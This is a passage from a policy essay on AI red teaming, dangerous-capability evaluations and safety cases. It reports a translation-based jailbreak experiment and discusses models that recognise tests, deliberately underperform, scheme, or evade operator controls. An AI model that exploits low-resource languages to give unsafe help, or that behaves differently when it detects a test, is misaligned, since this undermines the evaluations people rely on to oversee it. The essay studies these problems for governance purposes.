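If the people who write the prompts share a language and a legal system, their tests may miss dangers that arise elsewhere. Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, checked this with a small experiment on Llama 3.1 8B, an openly available model from Meta. He used software to translate 100 harmful requests from a standard dataset into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. A second model labeled each response as safe or unsafe. He left out the 25 copyright requests because they turned out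 to measure ability, since the model could reproduce English song lyrics but could not write fluent Yoruba ones.

The remaining 75 requests produced no unsafe responses in English. In the other five languages, 35 of 375 responses, or 9.3 percent, were unsafe. The unsafe responses were concentrated in requests with extra context, where the rate ranged from 12 percent in Tagalog to 24 percent in Swahili and Yoruba.

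Gaikwad describes the experiment as an existence proof, and it supports little more than that. The 24 percent figure for Yoruba rests on six responses that no Yoruba speaker has checked. His statistical test also treats the 375 foreign-language prompts as separate observations, although they are five versions of the same 75 requests, so the result is less certain than the reported probability of about one in 800 suggests. Microsoft's team, however, found that a different small model's English safety training carried over "surprisingly well" to Chinese, Spanish and Dutch. Those languages have far more text online than Yoruba does, so the two findings may well be compatible.

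Gaikwad's argument is stronger than his data. Automated attackers often beat people on standard tests, and some researchers have concluded that human red teamers are becoming unnecessary. Gaikwad replies that a program searching a fixed list of harms will search it very thoroughly but will not find harms missing from the list. He compares this with academic cryptographers, who spent years perfecting the mathematics while thieves robbed cash machines by exploiting careless installation and bank procedures. He would separately measure how efficiently testers search the known harms and how quickly they discover new ones.

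He also says he would be proved wrong if, for example, an automated attacker that started from an English list of harms found locally specific harms elsewhere as often as local testers do. The models used for this work have improved quickly, so the test is worth repeating with each new generation.

### Has the original exercise been lost?

Majumdar and colleagues describe red teaming as a critical-thinking exercise that people without technical training can do, and they argue that testing a finished model "misses the point". Their red team would start before anyone had written code, by asking whether the problem needed AI and what might go wrong if the product succeeded. It would then continue through design, data, development, release and maintenance until the system is retired. They also want a process for turning findings into fixes, and they regard red teaming without one as a performance.

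They are right about what is missing, but their history is slightly oversimplified. They complain that security specialists and AI companies have turned red teaming into a strictly adversarial exercise. But playing the enemy was part of red teaming from the start, as the Prussian red pieces show, and the Defense Science Board listed it alongside devil's advocacy as a legitimate form. Computer security had also dropped the devil's advocate from its definition long before AI companies borrowed the term, so the companies mostly inherited that omission. Some companies may employ people who challenge their plans under another job title, and a published account of red teaming would not mention them.

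The reply to Majumdar and colleagues is that a new technology needs a narrower, repeatable test. In the Frontier Model Forum's paper, Anthropic called AI red teaming "presently more art than science" and said that companies needed a standard process to measure what models can do and to compare them. If the result depends on which experts ran the test, a company can't tell whether its new model is safer than the last one.

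In current practice, repeatable tests make models easier to compare. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) reports that the leading open-weight model, which anyone can download, broke the rules on 44 percent of 1,849 prompts about misusing computers. Every closed frontier model stayed under 16 percent, and the best two stayed under 1 percent. All three authors work for Scale AI, which sells services to AI developers, but a company choosing a model could still use these figures. The *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026), from the software security organization OWASP, also stresses reproducible findings. Its eight phases, from planning and reconnaissance to reporting and repair, keep much of the structure of a security exercise.

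This supports adding a repeatable test, but not dropping the open-ended work. Bullwinkel and colleagues would call much of Scale's exercise benchmarking. At Anthropic, experts first explored what the model could do, and the company then built its repeatable tests from their findings. A company that kept only the repeatable tests would eventually be testing for outdated dangers.

### What governments wrote down

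Two months after the DEF CON competition, President Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) defined red teaming as a "structured testing effort" to find weaknesses in an AI system, often with the developers' help, according to Covington's *Biden Administration Releases Artificial Intelligence Executive Order* (2023). The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *AI Hacking in the White House's Executive Order* pointed out that this was broader than NIST's security definition because it covered more than security and did not require testers to act like attackers.

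The order took most of its definition of red teaming from the companies, including the focus on the AI system and on cooperation with its developers. It also required companies developing the most powerful models to report their red-teaming results to the federal government, but it set no score that a model had to reach before release. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

CSET had warned in 2023 that if legislators treat red teaming as another word for testing and never agree on a definition, their requirement will be "wide open for interpretation". The order did define red teaming, but so loosely that the warning still applied. A company could have met the definition by paying contractors to type prompts for a week or by having skilled attackers target the whole product. Edelman's research on employment law suggests that companies then tend to settle on a convenient procedure,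 and officials come to accept it as compliance.

Even with more experience, the field did not settle on a standard. In December 2024, CSET brought together people from universities, government and companies, who agreed that the field had no best practices and did not fully agree on whether red teaming has to be adversarial. CSET was concerned that people hear "we will red-team this model for safety" as a promise that the model will be safe, when red teaming can prove that a weakness exists but not that there are none. It suggested attacking a version of the model without safeguards for comparison, and asking a body such as NIST to collect good practices. The EU's Code of Practice avoids part of the problem by treating red teaming as one testing method among several.

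The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, on a 2026 executive order, says that companies that join the new US federal framework may face more probing questions about their red-teaming results. Joining is now voluntary, so a company that would prefer not to answer can stay out.

NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), the most detailed recent guidance, deals with a different danger. It is for organizations that train or test highly capable AI agents, which federal agencies now call "super intelligence" agents. It covers incidents in which an agent does something significant that nobody told it to do and gets around its operator's controls. The ten recommended practices include monitoring for unexpected activity, checking that the monitors work, shutting the activity down and notifying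 the government. Red teaming is not one of the ten headings, but security red teams were set up to test detection and response. Checking whether a company could follow this guidance would therefore require the older kind of exercise, which tests the organization, with the company's own AI system as the intruder.

### Scoring the journey

These marks are based on the assumption that red teaming is meant to find dangers early enough to change a decision about releasing or using a system. Each column compares one version with the one before it.

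| Feature | Computer security | AI companies | Executive order 14110 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is examined | weakened: defences, no longer plans | weakened: mostly a model's outputs, though some teams attack whole products | kept |
| Who examines it | kept: authorized attackers, independent of the defenders | weakened: often colleagues, invited experts or software | kept: the definition mentions working with developers |
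| What counts as good enough | strengthened: attackers get in or they don't | weakened: testers disagree about what is harmful | unclear: left to later guidance |
| What follows from a bad result | kept: defenders learn and repair | unclear: companies report fixes, but some testers describe orders to stop | kept: no duty to delay a release |
| What outsiders can see | kept: very little | strengthened: some companies publish summaries | strengthened: results went to the government until 2025 |

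AI red teaming clearly improves on the military original only in making its results more visible. OpenAI published a summary of its GPT-4 results, which a Pentagon red team would have kept secret.

The most disputable mark is the "weakened" that AI companies receive for what they examine. A security team that tested only a company's network would never have discovered that its chatbot could help someone make a weapon, so a reader who thinks the main danger lies in the model could reasonably change the mark to "strengthened". Even without that mark, the companies' version of red teaming is still weaker, because its testers are less independent and have no agreed standard. Independence would be easier to restore than an agreed standard. A company could keep its present testers and methods but have the testers report, as the Navy's team did, to someone outside the product's management who can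 delay its release.

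## Evaluations: from a research measurement to a condition of release

AI companies usually call their repeatable tests "evaluations", or "evals". The word covers at least four activities, which produce different kinds of evidence. Suppose a company wants to know whether its model could help someone make a dangerous virus. It could:

- run a benchmark of virology questions and report the percentage the model gets right;
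- run a dangerous-capability test, in which the model, often with its safeguards switched off, tries to plan the work and correct mistakes in a laboratory procedure;
- test how the model tends to behave, for example whether it agrees to help when a user disguises the request;
- run a trial with people, giving some volunteers the model and others only a search engine, and compare how far each group gets with a harmless version of the task.

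Different kinds of tests can give different results for the same model. A model might know a great deal of virology but refuse to discuss it, or give expert advice that a beginner can't follow. Readers who are told only that a model "passed its safety evaluations" can't tell which kind of test it passed.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) documents a similar confusion over "uplift", a common term for how much a model helps people do something. The research organization RAND uses it for any improvement in human performance from access to AI. Britain's institute uses it for the help a model might give bad actors with harmful tasks. Anthropic used it in much the same way as the British institute but gave no method for measuring it. OpenAI rarely used the word, and meant the improvement from one model version to the next. These examples date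 from 2024 and 2025, so the companies may have changed their wording since. But an official who read "little uplift" in both companies' reports could have taken it to mean the same thing, when one report was describing how much a model helped people and the other how much it improved on the previous version.

The guidelines reserve the term "AI evaluation RCT" for randomized trials that measure the effects of access to AI. They call for keeping the model version fixed, checking whether the control group is using AI anyway, and recording how experienced participants are with AI. They also warn that a well-run trial with a badly chosen outcome gives "a credible answer to the wrong question". The researchers say they have not yet tested whether following their 33 guidelines makes studies better.

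One of the guidelines, which sets the threshold for new claims at a p-value below 0.005 instead of the usual 0.05, needs care in safety work. The stricter threshold protects against false alarms, but it also makes a small trial more likely to miss a real danger. The researchers partly address this by asking for the effect size and its uncertainty, which a company should report even when the result is "not significant".

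### From a proposal to a government office

In May 2023, Toby Shevlane of Google DeepMind and colleagues from companies, universities and non-profits argued for dangerous-capability tests in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*. They wanted developers to test whether a model could, for example, attack computers or help someone acquire weapons, and to test separately whether it was inclined to cause harm. Developers would use the results to decide whether to continue training a model and whether to release it. Outside researchers and auditors would have access too. They also warned that people might come to trust such tests too much.

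Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, ARC Evals, now METR, tested whether the model could copy itself and gather resources without human help. OpenAI reported that the versions ARC Evals tested were ineffective at this. The testers did not have the final version and could not fine-tune the model (train it further for a particular task), and OpenAI alone decided whether to release it.

Companies then wrote dangerous-capability tests into their safety frameworks. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) is meant to identify highly capable models before the relevant risks emerge, and the company expects to revise it significantly over time. Under such a framework, a company typically chooses the test, runs it and sets the threshold, and can later change all three. The company also decides whether a bad result stops a release.

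Some companies have used this freedom cautiously. In May 2025, Anthropic had not established that Claude Opus 4 was dangerous, but it released the model with stronger protections against misuse for weapons because it could no longer rule out that the model needed them. This is a sensible place to put the burden of proof, since a company that waits for proof of danger may get it only after an attack.

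Governments then began testing models too. OpenAI and Anthropic have submitted models to the American institute since 2024, and Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026. Britain's institute will also test models from Microsoft, Google and xAI before release, according to ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing*. These testers don't work for the companies and may know classified details about weapons or attacks. But the American office had fewer than 200 staff, and The Next Web pointed out that the American arrangement had no basis in statute and gave the government no power to block a release.

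President Trump's June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, added a second route. It directed agencies to build a classified benchmark of models' cyber abilities, and the director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered". Developers could then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing a covered model to other trusted partners. The order expressly did not authorize mandatory licensing.

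The next steps looked less voluntary. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) reports that, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which removed them from public access. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. In July, the administration gave the "green light" for a broad launch.

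The Center is a liberal think tank and a harsh critic of this administration, but the law firm HSF Kramer (2026) also noted reports of the request to OpenAI. A White House official denied approving private companies' releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). Both accounts can be true because, although no law required approval, a company that had seen the government restrict Anthropic's models had good reason to wait for it.

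The part the tests played is much harder to establish. The Center's account does not connect either decision to a particular test result. The government finalized its testing framework in August but had not published it by 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). A month later, Conner was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) which models the framework covered.

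TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026) cites a report that the framework applies only to closed models, those whose developers control access. That would exclude open-weight models, for which testing before release matters most because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it.

Legal requirements for testing vary by jurisdiction. The EU already requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them, and its Code of Practice spells out the rules. California's legislators dropped SB 53's proposed requirement to hire outside auditors. Just Security argues that the American government would need a plausible basis in statute to require approval before release, and that courts would quickly stop an attempt without one.

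### What 50 failures can show

People tend to claim more for a test result as it passes from researchers to companies and officials. In a hypothetical case, a tester might write that a model failed 50 hacking tasks when given certain tools and a certain amount of time. The company might write in its summary that the model cannot carry out such attacks. An official might then tell the public that the government has tested the model and found it safe. Sahlin-Andersson's rules of logic describe this kind of edit.

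The first statement supports less than it seems to. Suppose that the 50 tasks are independent, that testers chose them at random from all the tasks of this kind, and that the model succeeds at a fraction *p* of such tasks. The chance that it fails all 50 is

(1 − *p*)^50.

If *p* were 20 percent, this chance would be about 1 in 70,000, so the testers could safely reject that figure. To find the highest rate they can't reject at the usual 95 percent level, they set the chance equal to 0.05 and solve:

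*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 0.058.

The true success rate could therefore still be about 6 percent, or it could be zero, and the test can't show which. The difference matters because an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts at a 6 percent success rate is almost certain to succeed at least once.

If a model fails every task, the upper bound on its success rate is roughly three divided by the number of tasks. A bound of 1 percent therefore takes about 300 tasks, and 0.1 percent takes about 3,000. Long tasks that imitate a real attack are expensive to build, so few testers will have that many.

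The independence of the tasks matters just as much. If the 50 tasks are five tasks, each in ten slightly different versions, and the model succeeds or fails at all ten versions of a task together, the testers have only five separate results, and the upper bound is about 45 percent.

### Poor attempts and recognized tests

Even a very long list of tasks only measures the model as the testers used it. Getting a model to show its full ability is called "elicitation", and it includes writing better prompts, supplying tools, allowing more attempts and training the model further. In 2023, Tom Davidson and colleagues surveyed such techniques in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* and found that most of them improved results as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would have. A low score may therefore reflect poor elicitation. The bound of 6 percent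 might be right for a model given a simple prompt but far too low once a determined group has spent a month on elicitation.

Trials with people have a similar problem. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* cites 2026 interviews in which 16 experts who had run such trials described participants' uneven skill with AI and rapidly changing models as recurring difficulties. Volunteers who have barely used a chatbot may gain little from one in an afternoon, but that finding would not transfer to someone who uses one every day.

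Models can also recognize when they are being tested. The International AI Safety Report, an assessment by a large group of experts, warned in February 2026 that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release. The same month, Anthropic reported that Apollo Research had tried out early versions of Claude Opus 4.6, which often remarked that they were being tested. Apollo declined to give a formal assessment because it did not think it could learn much about the model's behaviour from its tests without substantial further work.

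This damages tests of behaviour most directly, because a model that behaves well when it detects a test may behave differently elsewhere. It can also affect capability tests if a model deliberately does badly. The earlier calculation assumes that the model would perform the same way on similar tasks outside the test. If it would not, another 1,000 tasks would only give a more precise measure of how it behaves when tested.

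Testers can partly address a model's suspicion that it is being tested by making tests more realistic, reading the model's written reasoning for signs of suspicion, or interfering with the patterns inside the model that seem to represent being tested. When Anthropic interfered with such patterns in Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, misbehaviour increased somewhat. Apollo's decision not to give a verdict was also a useful result. A law that only required a company to obtain an evaluation would need to specify what happens when a competent evaluator reaches no conclusion.

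### The safety engineers' objection

Many safety engineers think that general tests, even well-run ones, cannot show a system to be safe. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that safety always concerns a particular system in a particular setting. Aviation authorities, for example, certify a specific aircraft design against specific requirements and have no certificate for vehicles in general. Similarly, a model's performance on puzzles or other generic tasks does not show that it is fit to help select military targets.

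Engineers who assess defence systems check whether a system meets its safety specification and whether it does its job in its intended setting without causing unacceptable risk. A general evaluation of a model cannot establish either, because it starts without a specification or a defined setting. Khlaaf and Myers West criticize the Pentagon's Task Force Lima for choosing capability evaluations over established defence methods when it examined general-purpose models.

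Their field also has standards for how much risk is acceptable. On a standard scale with four levels, a safety function at the lowest level may fail between 1 and 10 percent of the times it is needed, and one at the highest level between 0.001 and 0.01 percent. These failure rates are only loosely comparable to a model's success rate at dangerous tasks, but they give a rough idea of scale. An upper bound of 6 percent on the model's success rate, based on 50 tasks, would fit only the lowest level. To reach the highest, the model would have to fail about 30,000 tasks in a row.

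Evaluators can reply that a company releasing a general-purpose model can't list all its uses in advance, and that criminals won't submit their planned uses for certification. Testing the model itself gives some information about every product built on it. If the model can't complete the easiest steps of an attack, even with good tools and no safeguards, it is unlikely to complete the whole attack. Its failure on those steps therefore supports a stronger conclusion than the number of tasks alone would.

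Khlaaf and Myers West accept that systematic safety thinking can improve capability tests, but they dismiss many of the feared capabilities as speculative. Later events have weakened that part of their argument. Anthropic announced in April 2026 that Mythos had advanced hacking abilities, and the Center for American Progress says this prompted the June executive order.

A capability test can give a company a good reason to withhold a model, but it can't establish that the model is safe for choosing drug doses in a hospital. For that, the hospital needs tests of the whole system, designed with its own staff and patients in mind.

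### Calls for mandatory testing

On 8 December 2026, Microsoft asked Congress to make government testing compulsory for the most advanced models. Its *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) describes a system of testing by the company itself, by qualified outsiders and, for the most consequential risks, by government. Models at the "true frontier" would have to undergo government testing before release. Legislation would also give governments a range of powers in advance, starting with demands for more information, testing and safeguards, and possibly extending to limits on computing power or stronger public control.

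Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, asked in an accompanying blog post for legal authority to "halt and delay" the release of a model that the government considers too dangerous, as KBY Technologies' *Microsoft AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) reports. *Microsoft says 'AI is slipping beyond our control', seeks a safety law* (Constantin, 2026) adds that he wants a bipartisan law in the first half of 2027. Such a law would change the nature of the test, because the company that wants to sell the model would no longer be the one acting on a bad result.

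Microsoft also has a commercial reason to want clear rules. Smith complained in July, after the sudden export controls, that Washington was regulating AI without transparent rules (Stan, *Brad Smith*, 2026). A statute with published standards and a right to go to court would be easier to plan around than a request from the White House.

Endicott (2026), in *Microsoft doesn't follow the AI safety rules it just pitched to Congress*, suspects the company of trying to make it harder for smaller rivals to compete. Microsoft responds that the testing would apply only at the true frontier. Reports differ on the exemptions. Constantin writes that Microsoft wants to exempt open-weight models, while KBY Technologies describes an exemption only for those below the frontier. The narrower exemption is easier to defend because being free to download doesn't make a powerful model less dangerous.

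Smith concedes that agencies may lack skilled staff, move slowly or come under the influence of the companies they oversee. He proposes more public investment, objective regulators and review by judges, but whether these measures work could depend on solving the staffing problem. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined another proposal for mandatory testing. Under that proposal, the American institute could not block a release, and developers could go ahead if it missed a deadline, so the rule's strength would depend on how well the institute kept up. The same critique suggests that government testers might be quicker and more independent than a new industry of private assessors, since there are only about five frontier companies to assess.

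Microsoft wants governments to build on tests and standards that industry already uses, but keep authority over the requirements. Starting from scratch would waste years of work. But a government that adopted a company's 50-task test without asking what conclusions 50 failures can support would repeat the mistake of the judges Edelman studied and turn a weak inference into a legal requirement.

The plan may not become law. KBY Technologies cites reports that the Trump administration opposes AI regulation and would probably veto even a bipartisan bill.

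### Scoring the dangerous-capability test

These marks assume the same purpose as the marks for red teaming. The first column compares company practice with the 2023 proposal, and the last column describes a plan, not a law.

| Feature | Company tests | US government testing in 2026 | Microsoft's plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is examined | kept: dangerous abilities such as hacking and help with weapons | weakened: the order's benchmark covers only cyber abilities, though the separate agreements reach further | strengthened: the most consequential risks |
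| Who examines it | weakened: mainly the developer, with outsiders by invitation | strengthened: government staff, where companies agree | strengthened: government staff, by law |
| What counts as good enough | strengthened: written thresholds, which the company can revise | unclear: the classified threshold decides which models are covered | unclear: governments would set standards later |
| What follows from a bad result | kept: the developer decides | unclear: no formal power to block, but the government restricted releases | strengthened: the government could halt a release |
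| What outsiders can see | kept: many companies publish summaries | weakened: the framework remained unpublished in October | unclear: depends on the law |

Unlike red teaming, dangerous-capability testing gained independence and force as governments adopted it. A reader who thinks testing led to the export controls could change the middle column's entry for consequences from "unclear" to "strengthened". The lack of a standard would still be a problem, because a government that can halt a release without stating what test result would justify the halt can also approve a release on thin evidence.

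Legislators could reduce that risk before settling every threshold by requiring each test report to give the number of independent tasks, the tools and time the model had, any signs that it recognized the test, and the highest success rate consistent with the results. An official who reads that the model could succeed up to 6 percent of the time with the tools tested will find it harder to announce that it can't do the task.

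## Safety cases: from engineering through a system's life to an argument at release

An official who learns that a model could succeed at up to 6 percent of certain hacking tasks still has to decide whether 6 percent is low enough. In nuclear power, aviation and defence, people make such decisions using a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the safety case's formal introduction to 1965, in the British nuclear industry. The offshore oil and gas, rail and car industries also adopted it, and AI researchers and companies have been adapting it since 2024.

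### How engineers build the argument

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, illustrate the process with an aircraft's autopilot. Engineers start with the autopilot's surroundings, which include the aircraft, the weather, the pilots, and the sensors and how often each one fails. They write down what the autopilot has to do, such as keep the plane within a range of altitudes. Then they look for hazards, meaning circumstances that could lead to harm, such as the nose pitching down without a command.

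The engineers write safety requirements for the hazards and check that the requirements cover them all. They often have to repeat the process, because a remedy can create new hazards. For instance, a fire suppression system in the electronics bay can also fail. Once the requirements are settled, the engineers specify in detail how the autopilot will work and build it, and then they or others check that it meets the requirements. The more dangerous a failure would be, the more independent the checkers have to be.

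The safety case brings all this together for whoever decides whether the aircraft may enter service. One common format consists of claims, arguments and evidence. A claim might be that the autopilot copes with a faulty sensor, and the evidence might be a thousand simulator runs. The argument is the reasoning for why the runs support the claim, which they do only if the simulator reproduces the ways real sensors fail.

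According to Bloomfield and Rushby, aviation engineers are now very good at building what the requirements call for, and failures come from requirements that missed a hazard. In the two fatal crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, nobody had properly dealt with what a fault in a single sensor could do.

How safe a system must be is partly a political question. Khlaaf and Myers West cite Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found modern risk analysis. Starr thought that in a democracy, engineers should measure risks and let society's representatives decide which are acceptable. He suggested an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk people accept in everyday life.

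Engineers can turn a limit like this into a target for a particular piece of equipment, using the four-level scale of failure rates mentioned earlier. They call the steps safety integrity levels. Suppose that pressure in a chemical tank rises dangerously once every ten years and that the public will tolerate an explosion once every 50,000 years. The relief valve may then fail in at most one of every 5,000 emergencies, or 0.02 percent, which falls within level 3's range of 0.01 to 0.1 percent. British regulators also expect operators to keep reducing a risk until the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

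Testing alone often can't show that a system meets its target. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of an aircraft system that may fail critically less than once in a billion hours. If failures occur at a constant rate *λ*, the chance of seeing none in *T* hours is

e^(−*λT*).

Setting this equal to 0.05, as with the 50 hacking tasks, gives *T* ≈ 3/*λ*, or three billion hours (about 340,000 years) of flying without a failure. Engineers get the confidence that testing can't provide from their knowledge of how the system works and how they built it, and the argument in the safety case has to show that this knowledge justifies that confidence.

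The work continues after the system enters service. Staff keep a log of each hazard and who is dealing with it. A named person, the risk owner, accepts whatever risk remains or pays for further work. Staff must update the safety case whenever the system or its use changes, until the system is retired.

### Paper safety

A safety case can also become a document that people write to get a signature. Safety engineers call this "paper safety", and the best-known example is the safety case for the Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft. In September 2006, a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan soon after mid-air refuelling, and all 14 people on board died.

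BAE Systems, which manufactured the Nimrod, and the Ministry of Defence drew up a safety case for it between 2001 and 2005. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that leaking fuel had probably reached a hot air duct, and that the danger dated from modifications made decades earlier. In his view, a competent safety case would have caught the danger and the aircraft would not have been lost.

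BAE Systems had left about 40 percent of the hazards open and another 30 percent unclassified. A second company, QinetiQ, was supposed to advise independently but did not properly check the work, and the ministry's own team accepted it. Haddon-Cave blamed much of this on a shared assumption that an aircraft must be safe after some 30 years of flying. The people involved had produced a safety case, as the policy required, but it did almost nothing for the policy's purpose, so this was a gap between means and ends.

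Haddon-Cave still thought safety cases were worth having. He wanted them to be shorter and easier to understand, and he proposed renaming them "risk cases" to remind their authors what to look for. Feakins and colleagues say the Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them.

### The move into AI

Joshua Clymer and colleagues set out a version for advanced AI in early 2024. They sorted the arguments a developer could make into four kinds:

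- inability: the model can't cause the harm, even without safeguards;
- control: the safeguards would stop it;
- trustworthiness: the model could cause the harm but consistently behaves well;
- deference: an AI adviser that people have good reason to trust judges the model to be safe.

In October 2024, Marie Buhl and colleagues published *Safety cases for frontier AI*. Their example is an inability argument, in which the developer of a widely available model lists dangerous capabilities and gives evidence that the model has none of them. They did not claim that such a case would be good enough, even for near-future models.

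The definitions had shifted slightly by then. A Ministry of Defence standard describes a safety case as showing "that a system is safe for a given application in a given operating environment". Under Clymer's definition, a safety case has to show that serious harm is improbable once a developer deploys the system in a specific setting. Under Buhl's, it has to show that the system is "safe enough to deploy in a given way". Both definitions kept the setting, at least in words, but the safety case now had to justify deployment, which the ministry's definition does not mention.

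Britain's AI institute made safety cases part of its research program in 2024, and its staff helped write templates for them. Anthropic and Google DeepMind added safety cases to their safety frameworks. The International AI Safety Report and the Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities by a large international group, both take their definitions of a safety case from Clymer's and Buhl's papers. Many readers will therefore know the safety case only in its AI form.

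Safety engineers had some influence on this. Robin Bloomfield and Heidy Khlaaf helped write a set of safety case templates for autonomous vehicles in 2021, which Goemans, Buhl and colleagues say shaped their own template in *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024). Bloomfield and Khlaaf both later criticized how AI developers approach safety.

### One argument, from top to bottom

Goemans and colleagues, from the British institute and a think tank called the Centre for the Governance of AI, wrote a template for arguing that a model poses no unacceptable risk of cyberattacks. They chose an inability argument because it is the simplest kind and the one researchers understand best.

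The safety case first divides attacks into conventional and novel ones. "Novel" means anything that isn't conventional, so every attack belongs to one of the two groups. The safety case then breaks the claim about conventional attacks into successively narrower claims.

| Claim about the model | Why the next claim down would support it | A doubt the template records |
|---|---|---|
| It adds no unacceptable risk of conventional attacks | A model that can't help with the easiest dangerous attacks probably can't help with harder ones | Governments keep some methods of attack secret |
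| It can't lift a technical non-expert to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice when attacking critical infrastructure | Finding and exploiting flaws in practice systems resembles the real work | Evaluators may pick tasks that the model does badly |
| It scores no higher than an apprentice on those practice tasks | The tests cover the ways in which an attacker would use the model | Other people may have better methods for drawing out its abilities |
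| It stayed below the apprentice's score in each test | The testers tried hard enough, and the model did not hold back | Further training may fail to reveal a hidden ability |

The practice tasks are "capture the flag" exercises, in which the player breaks into a system to find a hidden string of text. They are easy to score because the player either finds the string or doesn't. To set the pass mark, evaluators need to know how well non-experts and apprentices would do without the model. Goemans and colleagues would like to test this by experiment, though they admit that volunteers may not try as hard as real criminals.

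This is a clear improvement on a bare test score because someone who disagrees can point to the exact step they reject. The weakest step may be the inference that a model that fails at the easiest attacks will also fail at harder ones, because "easiest" means easiest for people. A model might fail at something an apprentice finds simple and still be very good at searching a million lines of code for a flaw. The template's remark that models were very unlikely to hold back deliberately is also less convincing now, since models have become better at recognizing tests.

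The half of the argument about novel attacks is much shorter. Since a company can't test for an attack no one has imagined, Goemans and colleagues place three pieces of evidence directly under the claim that novel attacks pose no unacceptable risk: signs that the company monitors both its model and the wider threat, a protocol for revising the safety case when something new turns up, and an emergency protocol for taking the model offline.

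Feakins and colleagues single out this claim because it has evidence but no argument. They don't write out the argument, but it would have to be roughly that the company would notice a new kind of attack, someone would trace it to the model, the company would withdraw the model in time, the withdrawal would stop the attacks, and the harm done before then would be small enough to accept.

Goemans and colleagues acknowledge some of the difficulties: harm may come faster than the company can respond, nobody can withdraw an open model once people have copied it, and a company has strong financial reasons not to shut its product down. They leave the answers to whoever writes a full case. But even without the argument, the three documents can look sufficient. Two of them are written procedures, and American judges often treated the mere existence of an employer's procedure as enough.

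The evidence also concerns how well a company would react if its model turned out to be able to do something new, which has little to do with inability. That may be a good reason to release a model, but it is not the reason given in the template's title.

Companies can probably no longer make an inability argument about hacking for the strongest models. A company whose model can hack as well as Anthropic's Mythos has to argue from safeguards or from the model's good behaviour, and Goemans and colleagues did not develop either argument.

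### The missing years before release

Feakins and colleagues are more concerned about timing. An aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development. They also test it, for example against bird strikes, but no one would call an engine safe only because it passed its tests. Feakins and colleagues think AI safety cases come close to this reasoning, because the developer looks for problems in a finished model, finds none, and concludes that it can release the model.

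A case that covered the whole life of a model would start before training. Managers would consider whether a new design might perform better but make the model's written reasoning harder to follow, which would take away one way of supervising it. Researchers would decide what to do about training data that could teach the model how to make weapons. In a short example from Feakins and colleagues, there is too much of this data for a developer to remove it all, so the developer trains the model to refuse dangerous requests. Because that training is imperfect, the developer adds another safeguard. Finally, a named person accepts the remaining risk and a side effect of the refusal training, that the model may flatter its users more.

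The criticism applies unevenly. Goemans and colleagues cover the period after release with their monitoring and revision protocols, and they say that they considered only deployment decisions. They expect later safety cases to inform training decisions too. Researchers at the British institute have also discussed a separate safety case for the early stage of training. Feakins and colleagues dislike this idea because training decisions affect every later stage, and separate documents make that connection easy to miss.

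But people who borrow an idea often miss what its authors left for later. Feakins and colleagues cite Bowen and colleagues as an example. Bowen and colleagues, who are AI researchers, wrote that under British defence standards, evaluators need only confirm "a single compelling safety case", after which "testing can stop". The Ministry of Defence requires nearly the opposite. Feakins and colleagues suspect that the misreading came from AI papers, but they can't show it.

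They also question why anyone would borrow the term. The AI papers recommend safety cases partly because nuclear power and aviation use them. That recommendation has value only if AI developers also adopt the methods that made safety cases useful in those industries. Otherwise, developers benefit from the older industries' reputation without doing the same work.

The alternative in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* has problems of its own. Its example of risk reduction is work by OpenAI and Apollo Research that cut a model's rate of scheming (secretly pursuing its own goals) from over 10 percent to under 1 percent. That is a reduction by a factor of at least ten, just enough for the lowest safety integrity level, and the rates come from tests that a model might recognize as tests. Feakins and colleagues also concede that if a model had even a negligible chance of causing human extinction, the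 severity of the harm would appear to be infinite. They believe the British rule about disproportionate cost helps with this, but it's hard to see how, because no cost is out of proportion to an infinite harm.

### Who sets the pass mark

In the engineering version, the limit on risk is set first, from outside, and the safety case then has to show that the system stays within it. Khlaaf and Myers West found this order reversed in the version of Google DeepMind's framework that they examined in early 2025, which refers to "a robustness target set based on a safety case". The company itself would use its safety case to decide how strong the safeguards had to be, and presumably also to show that they were strong enough.

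More charitably, DeepMind may have meant something similar to what engineers do when they work out targets for individual parts as they go along. The relief valve, for example, got its target failure rate from an analysis of the tank. But that target depended on how often the public would accept an explosion, and neither the valve's manufacturer nor the plant's owner chose that number. The passages that Khlaaf and Myers West quote contain no comparable limit set by outsiders.

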